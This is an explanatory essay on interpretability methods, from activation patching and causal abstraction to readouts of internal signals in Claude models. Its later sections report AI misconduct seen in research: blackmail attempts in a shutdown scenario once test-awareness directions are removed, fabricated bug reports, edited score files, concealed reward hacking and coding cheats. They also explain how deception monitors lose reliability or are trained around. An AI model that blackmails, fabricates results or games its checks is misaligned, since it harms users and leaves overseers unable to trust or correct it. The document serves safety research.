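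Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose. If a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the counterpart, and v the value the researcher sets, then

dose = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 when the neuron keeps its original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the counterpart's value. For the true statement above, zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = −4. For the false one it gives +4, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. In the four models, the dose from zero ablation and from mean ablation varied from pair to pair and sometimes fell outside the range of natural values. Mean ablation was close to neutral on average, but a pair whose two activations were close could still get a large dose.

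The value that replaces a head's output also affects the rescaling before the model's output. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, zero ablation reduced the divisor used in this rescaling on every token in the test, while substituting a value from other text reduced it on about 91% of them. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been helping, so such a rise doesn't show that the head normally works against the correct answer.

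### Opening a dormant path

Taking the replacement from a real input avoids extreme values for a single neuron, but it doesn't guarantee a natural state when a researcher patches only one direction of a layer. The direction often comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it so that patching changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem with a network that copies its input x:

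h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2·h2 + h3

The output depends on h3. Changing h2 would also change the output, but h2 is always 0. h1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output.

In a base run with x = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1), and in a source run with x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. We can also patch along the direction that mixes h1 and h2 equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

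This patch works as well as the one on h3, but through a path the network never uses. The source input changed h1, and the patch converted part of that change into activity in h2. Patching h1 or h2 alone would have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, again using the name task. The model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to later heads through the running total. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this information in the running total and another among the layer 8 neurons, which earlier work had found to contribute little. They then measured how much each patch reduced the margin in favour of the correct name. A 100% reduction would leave the two names tied.

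| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction among the neurons removed nearly half of the margin, while patching every neuron at once slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers left out the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. The direction in the running total passed the same checks and resembled the direction that the later heads are most sensitive to. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction that strongly changed the answer, which supports the suspicion about the neurons.

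Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, removing the disconnected part from the h3 direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shortened direction gives an output of only 1.8. However, that figure depends on leaving the direction unscaled. If it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5, as it is for what remains of the misleading direction when that is rescaled too. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network, which still supports the wider objection that it can't define what counts as an illusion.

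Wu and colleagues also argue in their reply that the layer 8 result is too weak to need explaining. Patching that direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They usually see much higher rates and would treat 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components may jointly produce the answer, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the margin, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself.

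Wu and colleagues prefer to call the dormant path a fact about the network that an intervention has revealed. That fairly describes what the network could do. But the −8% from patching the whole layer is strong evidence against the claim that this layer normally supplies the position of the name.

Comparing a learned direction with the whole state is useful more generally. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the copying network this is exact:

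| Direction patched | Change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| h3 | +4 |
| Whole state | +4 |

The effects of the first two directions cancel when a researcher patches the whole state. Patching a learned direction can change the output more than patching the whole state only if the rest of the state pushes the output the opposite way.

DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find such directions. On one movie-review task, patching a single learned direction in the final state of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, changing only the training objective to target the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess at that final state. Even the direction in GPT-2's running total that passed the checks had a larger effect than the whole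 state (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside each learned direction's effect.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have used interventions to find where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupt the model's representation of the tower, restore the original activations at one place, and see whether "Paris" returns as the answer. A natural next step is to edit the weights at the place that restored it. ROME, a method from 2022, changes one layer's output weights W to

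W′ = W + a bᵀ

where b detects the subject and a is what the edit adds to the layer's output. The method chooses the two lists so that the model will say "Rome" instead, with as little other change as possible.

But in 2023 Hase and colleagues found that the restoration test gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where the fact was apparently not stored. The original two-unit network, whose output is u1, shows why this is possible. To make it output 0 when X is present, an engineer can change the rule to

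output = u1 − u2

The edit works perfectly by acting through u2, which had no effect before. A successful edit shows that the chosen weights can override the old answer, whether or not they produced it.

Makelov and colleagues connect this with dormant paths. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found that ROME's edits often had about the same effect as an intervention along one direction of a layer's neurons. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. Editing any of many layers can therefore create a new route from the subject to the answer, even if that layer played little part in recalling the original fact.

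### Matching a network to a simpler model

A mechanism should explain more than one successful change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes this requirement precise. A simple causal model explains the network if matched interventions on both give matching results.

The researcher first pairs each variable V in the simple model with a part U of the network. For a base input and a source input, the test is whether

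network(base; U ← U(source)) = model(base; V ← V(source))

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs that pass. A score of 100% means the simple model correctly predicts the result of every intervention tested, though not necessarily of untested ones.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model's activations for months form a circle, so the model might move six steps around the circle from August to February. It might instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Both procedures give the same answers, and the circle is easy to decode from the activations at the word "August".

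The interventions supported the explanation that the model uses addition. When the researchers replaced the month or the number of steps just before a set of neurons in layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer over 95% of the time. When they replaced the month just after those neurons, accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower, as expected if the neurons combine the month and the number of steps. Probes could not reliably find the circle at the position where the model writes its answer until layers 22 to 25.

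The strongest evidence came from patching between tasks. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They also copied results from month questions into addition problems. If the model had already converted its sum to a month, the copied result would have been the same for 3 and 15, since both mean March, but Llama usually gave different numbers for the two. In over 60% of cases it gave the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Even when Llama had answered the month question wrongly, copying its internal result into an addition problem recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

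The researchers used DAS to find the relevant directions, so its tendency to exaggerate effects is a concern. But they trained the directions separately for each task and never trained them to make patching between tasks work. They also traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Groups of these neurons track the sum in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. Some uncertainty remains because the predicted answers often did not appear, and steering the cycles directly required a push ten times their usual strength.

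### When several explanations fit

The pairing between the simple model and the network can itself perform the computation that a researcher attributes to the network. Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b. Its hidden activations differ for each of the four possible inputs, but its output is just a. A researcher wants to show that it computes whether a and b differ. With a flexible enough pairing, each patch could compute that answer from the source's hidden activations, then put the network into a state that outputs it. Every patched run would match the simple model, even though the network never compares a and b.

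Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted pairing can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name task, even though the models could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers learn little from causal abstraction unless they also make assumptions about how networks represent information.

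Researchers most often assume that variables correspond to linear directions, which gives the pairing much less freedom. But Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear pairing can score higher than the network's own accuracy and may partly "learn the task". Random-weight controls and tests on tasks not used in training are therefore still necessary.

Even without a flexible pairing, more than one circuit can reproduce a behaviour. In the capped network, a circuit containing only u1 gives the right output on every input, as does one containing only u2. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through explanations of small networks that compute logical functions. They found multiple circuits for the same behaviour, multiple interpretations of the same circuit, and multiple algorithms that passed the causal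 tests.

Further interventions sometimes show whether a unit is the whole mechanism. If u1 were the whole mechanism in the capped network, removing it would abolish the output, but the output stays at 1. In the copying network, it is harder to tell whether h3 or the misleading direction carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the misleading direction carry the signal and turns the other two axes into a disconnected unit and a dormant one, while the network's outputs stay the same. In a real language model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, which is a reason to prefer the original description.

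Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts behaviour and lets them control it. Wu and colleagues similarly accept that one network can have several valid abstractions. A non-unique explanation is enough for an engineer who only wants to change an answer, but not for someone who claims that the network normally reaches that answer through one particular unit rather than another.

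### Curve detectors

Some units in InceptionV1 have labels with much better support. *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced the cat-and-car neuron, also described a family of units that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. The photographs and synthetic images that most activated these units suggested the label "curve", and the researchers then looked for further evidence.

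Researchers drew artificial curves and varied the orientation, curvature and background. The units responded to curves near their preferred orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. The researchers also rotated photographs that activated one unit. As that unit's activation faded, the unit for the next orientation became active.

The units do this through their weights. Each curve detector receives positive weights from earlier units that detect lines and simpler curves, arranged along the arc it responds to most strongly, and negative weights from units for opposing orientations. In later layers, units for circles, spirals and other curved shapes take input from the curve detectors. The researchers also set all the weights of a small replacement circuit by hand, using only their account of the algorithm, and its units behaved much like the originals.

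| Evidence | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Artificial curves | The units respond to objects or textures that happen to contain curves, or to any line |
| Tuning across orientations | The units are general curve detectors with no preferred orientation |
| Weights from earlier units | The response comes mainly from an unrelated trigger |
| Connections to later units | The units are like the original u2, with nothing reading them |
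| Hand-built replacement | The account of the weights is too vague or incomplete to produce the response |

The researchers could not explain many of the smaller weights. A hand-built circuit that behaves similarly shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient, but not that the original contains nothing else. The connections to later units also don't show how much the curve detectors contribute to a particular label, such as "dog". But the account predicts responses to new images, identifies the weights that produce them, and is specific enough for someone to rebuild the circuit from it. The same paper's interpretation of 4e:55 as a neuron for cats and cars had no comparable support from tests with artificial shapes or a working replacement.

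## Reports of internal signals in large language models

Researchers have tested few units as thoroughly as the curve detectors. A signal for deception or an unspoken thought is harder to test, because nobody can draw examples of it. Anthropic has nonetheless reported such signals in the language models it sells, along with signals for emotions and for the suspicion of being tested. Researchers read the activations for all of these signals, but only for some did they also change the activations and observe what the model did.

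### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. To test the feature's effect, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest recorded activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

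This is good evidence that the feature's activity indicates the bridge and that changing the feature changes the output. It shows little about how much the feature contributes at its usual strength. In the same study, activity was a poor guide to contribution. On a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most. Templeton and colleagues admit that they partly cherry-picked this example.

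Templeton and colleagues also found a feature for secrecy, whose top examples mention covert operations and anonymous donations. When they fixed it at five times its maximum activation, the model's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. The feature can therefore produce deception, but its ordinary activity doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone. They caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A model needs some representation of secrecy to summarise a spy novel. Similarly, features for destructive AI became active when people asked the model about itself, but the model might use them to explain that it was trained to be harmless.

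In one experiment, researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so, although a model of this kind cannot forget a word on request. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers fixed that feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The feature would still make a poor lie detector, because it responds to dilemmas of all kinds, including other people's.

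### Reading words from the middle layers

Two years later, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that needs no SAE. Their "Jacobian lens" gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. They first calculated how a small change to the running total h at one layer would change the final running total, at the same position and at later ones. They then averaged these slopes over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

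J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

As before, W_U converts the final activations into a score for each token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. Without J, the calculation resembles VocabProj, which skips the later layers.

Because J is an average over other texts, a word in the readout might not affect the answer to the current prompt. To test for an effect, the researchers measured the activation along each of two words' directions and swapped the two values, leaving everything else at that point unchanged.

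| Word in the readout | Word exchanged for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Soccer", just before the model names a sport it has "thought of" | "Rugby" | It names rugby |
| "spider", in a question about the legs of the animal that spins webs | "ant" | It answers 6 instead of 8 |
| "fight", as a planned rhyme for "night" | "light" | It writes "morning light" instead of "coming fight" |
| "France", in a question about the country's capital | "China" | It gives China's capital |

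On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, the exchange produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, so the model seems to use the intermediate step before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "6".

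Another experiment shows that the same activation can affect a model's output in some tasks and have little or no effect in others. The model was given a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates in four tasks. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

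The lens can also miss information that the model uses. A model has to keep track of line length to break lines at the right column. The readout contained no number words while the model did this, but they appeared when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information or does not use it.

### "Count to five"

In the paper's best-known example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "count to five and introspect deeply", and it wrote the numbers one to five. While it did so, the readout contained "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". The researchers present this as an illustration of how to interpret the lens and describe no intervention in this example. The example is evidence that these directions were active while the model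 counted. The words about introspection may have appeared only because the prompt asked for introspection.

Mint accurately describes the set-up as counting and introspecting at the same time. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* says that "counting", "consciousness" and "five" were active "during silent counting" and that none of them appears in the output, which it gives as "One. Two. Three. Four. Five." But the model wrote the numbers out, and "five" is in that output. "Monologue" is also too strong, because the lens produces a ranked list of separate tokens, and the paper warns that such a list doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. The paper isn't entirely cautious either, since it calls the method a window into a model's "thought processes".

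Other experiments provide better evidence that a model can hold a concept it isn't writing about. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy a sentence and either told them to think about an unrelated concept, such as citrus fruits, told them to ignore it, or gave no instruction about it. The concept appeared in the readout in a substantial share of trials when models were told to think about it, less often when they were told to ignore it, and almost never without an instruction. Since the copied text was the same, the instruction must have caused the difference.

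To test whether an internal signal could affect what the model reports, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it. While it read this message, they added a direction representing a concept, such as "lightning", to its activations. In most trials, the model named the right concept when it answered the question, without having used the word earlier in its reply.

Emotional words in the readout are harder to interpret. When the researchers told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence, both "bridge" and "damn" appeared in the readout. Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of such trials, compared with 30% for the same model before its training as an assistant. It never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The paper calls it speculative to interpret the word as annoyance at having failed, because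 the instruction itself might produce the word whether or not the model fails.

The paper claims that some representations function like consciously accessible information in people, in that they are available for report and reasoning. It takes no position on subjective experience, although *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that many readers took it to say that Claude is conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the results don't settle the question. In one experiment, removing the strongest lens directions made models describe their own processing in more mechanical language. It had the same effect on their descriptions of a person waiting for bad news, so the directions seem to support writing about experience in general.

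### Suspicion of being tested

Gurnee and colleagues used both a readout and an intervention to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of being tested. In their scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", and later "survival" and "shutdown". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

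The researchers then removed the directions for a list of words that suggest an artificial situation, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

| | Nothing removed | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

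If the removal made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the altered runs would be about one in 10,000. This is good evidence that the directions helped prevent blackmail. Other factors also prevented it, because the model still declined in 93% of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

Zero attempts in 180 runs is less reassuring than it looked, because part of the good behaviour depended on a signal that the situation was artificial, and that signal might be absent in real use. The experiment doesn't show how the model produces the signal or how the signal leads to a refusal. Removing it may also have affected more than suspicion of a test, because "fake" can stand for other things.

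### Deception as a subject and as an act

In the blackmail scenario, "fake" seems to describe the situation. The word appeared for a different reason in an incident from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. During an audit, the model searched for recent interpretability research and received forged results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. At one position in these results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In its reply, the model ignored the results and reported invented progress instead.

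Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognised the forgery and therefore left the results out. The position of the words makes it plausible that the model recognised the forgery, but a readout can't establish that this caused the omission. The model was also about to fabricate something itself, and a list of words doesn't show whose deception the words refer to.

In one case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "fake" fits the model's own conduct. After failing to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In a second case, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system they measured, and "manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false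 values.

In a third case from the same audit, a tool returned a wrong value and the model silently replaced it with the correct one. The word "hiding" had appeared in the readout before the tool returned anything. The researchers attribute the word to the instructions, which described tool use as private. Someone who looked only at the word and the later behaviour would probably have misread it as a sign of the model's intent.

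To separate deception as a subject from deception as an act, researchers have to vary the two independently. Simple examples would be:

| | Model is honest | Model deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Deception is the subject | It summarises a fraud trial accurately | It invents the verdict in a fraud trial |
| Deception is not the subject | It reports that its code failed a test | It reports that the failed test passed |

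A signal for the subject should be active in both cases about the trial, whether or not the summary is accurate. A signal for the act should be active for the invented verdict and the false test report, but inactive for the accurate summary and the honest test report. Comparing only the honest test report with the invented verdict would not distinguish the two signals, because those cases differ in both subject and act.

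Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function that checks credit card numbers. At the start of its answers, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". To control for the subject of the requests, they gave the same ones to a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. The lens showed almost none of these words in that model, so the requests don't explain them.

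But half of the requests involved no test to cheat on, so the words can't simply mark an act of cheating. They were also already present after the model had trained on documents about cheating, but before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. They may indicate a disposition to deceive, as the paper suggests, or knowledge about cheating that the model has come to associate with its own answers. The experiment supports the claim that the signal differs between the two models, but doesn't establish what the signal does.

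The same ambiguity affects emotions. According to the paper, Sofroniew and colleagues found that one direction represents an emotion whether the user, a story character or the assistant has it, so "afraid" alone doesn't show whose fear it is. Comparing a model before and after its training as an assistant can help, because both versions read the same words. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words such as "sorry" and "sympathy" were more prominent in the trained version while it was still reading the user's message. This is some evidence that they represent the assistant's reaction, though the sample is small.

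### When a correlation is enough

Someone who wants only a warning may not need to know whether the unit affects the output. In the two-unit network, an alarm connected to u2 would detect X without error, even though u2 has no effect on the output. A real alarm would make mistakes, and if the event were rare, false alarms could outnumber correct ones.

The signal also has to mark the event the user cares about. Gurnee and colleagues examined a second deliberately flawed model, which other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score AI answers and to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a comparison model's readout. This would help an auditor decide which model had the hidden aim, but would be of little use for deciding which of its answers the aim had affected, because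 the words appeared on prompts of every kind.

Setting u2 to zero would not repair the behaviour, however, because it would turn off the alarm without changing the output. A developer who wants to change a behaviour needs to find something that affects it, and an explanation of the behaviour must at least identify such a cause.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues with Claude Haiku 4.5 provides an example of such evidence. They interrupted the model in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to write reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one, and the model then had to summarise its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real.

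After training, the readout contained more words such as "ethical" and "honestly". Removing 176 directions for words of this kind raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. The directions therefore account for most of the improvement, and because the original model's score did not change, the removal probably did not just cause general damage. The result was less clear on a second test, with hidden instructions to mislead users. Removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

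### Why a correlation may not last

A monitor can become unreliable when the inputs change, even if the network stays the same. Suppose that a deception monitor wrongly flags half of all honest texts about fraud and 0.5% of other honest texts. If 1% of the honest texts in its test set are about fraud, it flags about 1% of them overall. At a law firm where 20% of honest texts concern fraud, the figure is

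0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 10.4%

The monitor would give about ten times as many false alarms because it partly detects the subject.

A signal can also disappear on new inputs. In the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the deception-related words did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding. This fits the model's behaviour, since its remaining misconduct was specific to coding, but it also means that success on coding prompts is no evidence that the monitor would detect deception elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues argued more generally in 2024 that interpretability can show a model will be safe in use only if the analysis holds on inputs unlike those on which researchers developed it.

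Further training changes the network. In the cheating model, the signal grew stronger during reinforcement learning on coding tasks and weaker during later safety training, which reduced but did not eliminate the misconduct. A threshold that suited one version might therefore miss cases in the next. The reflection training also altered the readout, although its examples did not demonstrate the tested behaviour. Developers would have to measure the monitor's hits and false alarms again after any such change.

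Training against the signal puts the most direct pressure on the correlation. Suppose that u1 = aX and u2 = bX, that the output is u1, and that ordinary training rewards an output of 1 when X is present. The output stands for a behaviour that the developers don't want but have rewarded by mistake. They notice that u2 accompanies it and add a penalty on u2. With X = 1, the loss is

(a − 1)² + αb²

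where α is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at a = 1 and b = 0. Training has removed the signal and left the behaviour exactly as it was.

Penalising u1 works better, because u1 produces the behaviour. The loss is then (a − 1)² + αa², which is lowest at a = 1/(1 + α), so with α = 1 the behaviour falls by half along with the signal. But this depends on there being no other route to the output. If the output is u1 + u2 and only u1 carries a penalty, the loss is

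(a + b − 1)² + αa²

and the minimum is at a = 0 and b = 1. The signal has gone, and the behaviour continues through the other unit. A causal signal is harder to separate from a behaviour than a mere correlate, but networks often have several routes to the same output.

Real training need not end this way. Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity, and this seems to have reduced it, at least in the earlier layers, instead of just moving it elsewhere. But they had to measure more than the quantity they penalised to find this out. For the same reason, a monitor that raises no alarm is poor evidence of good behaviour if its signal was part of the training objective. Developers would need a separate measure of the behaviour, or a signal they kept out of training.
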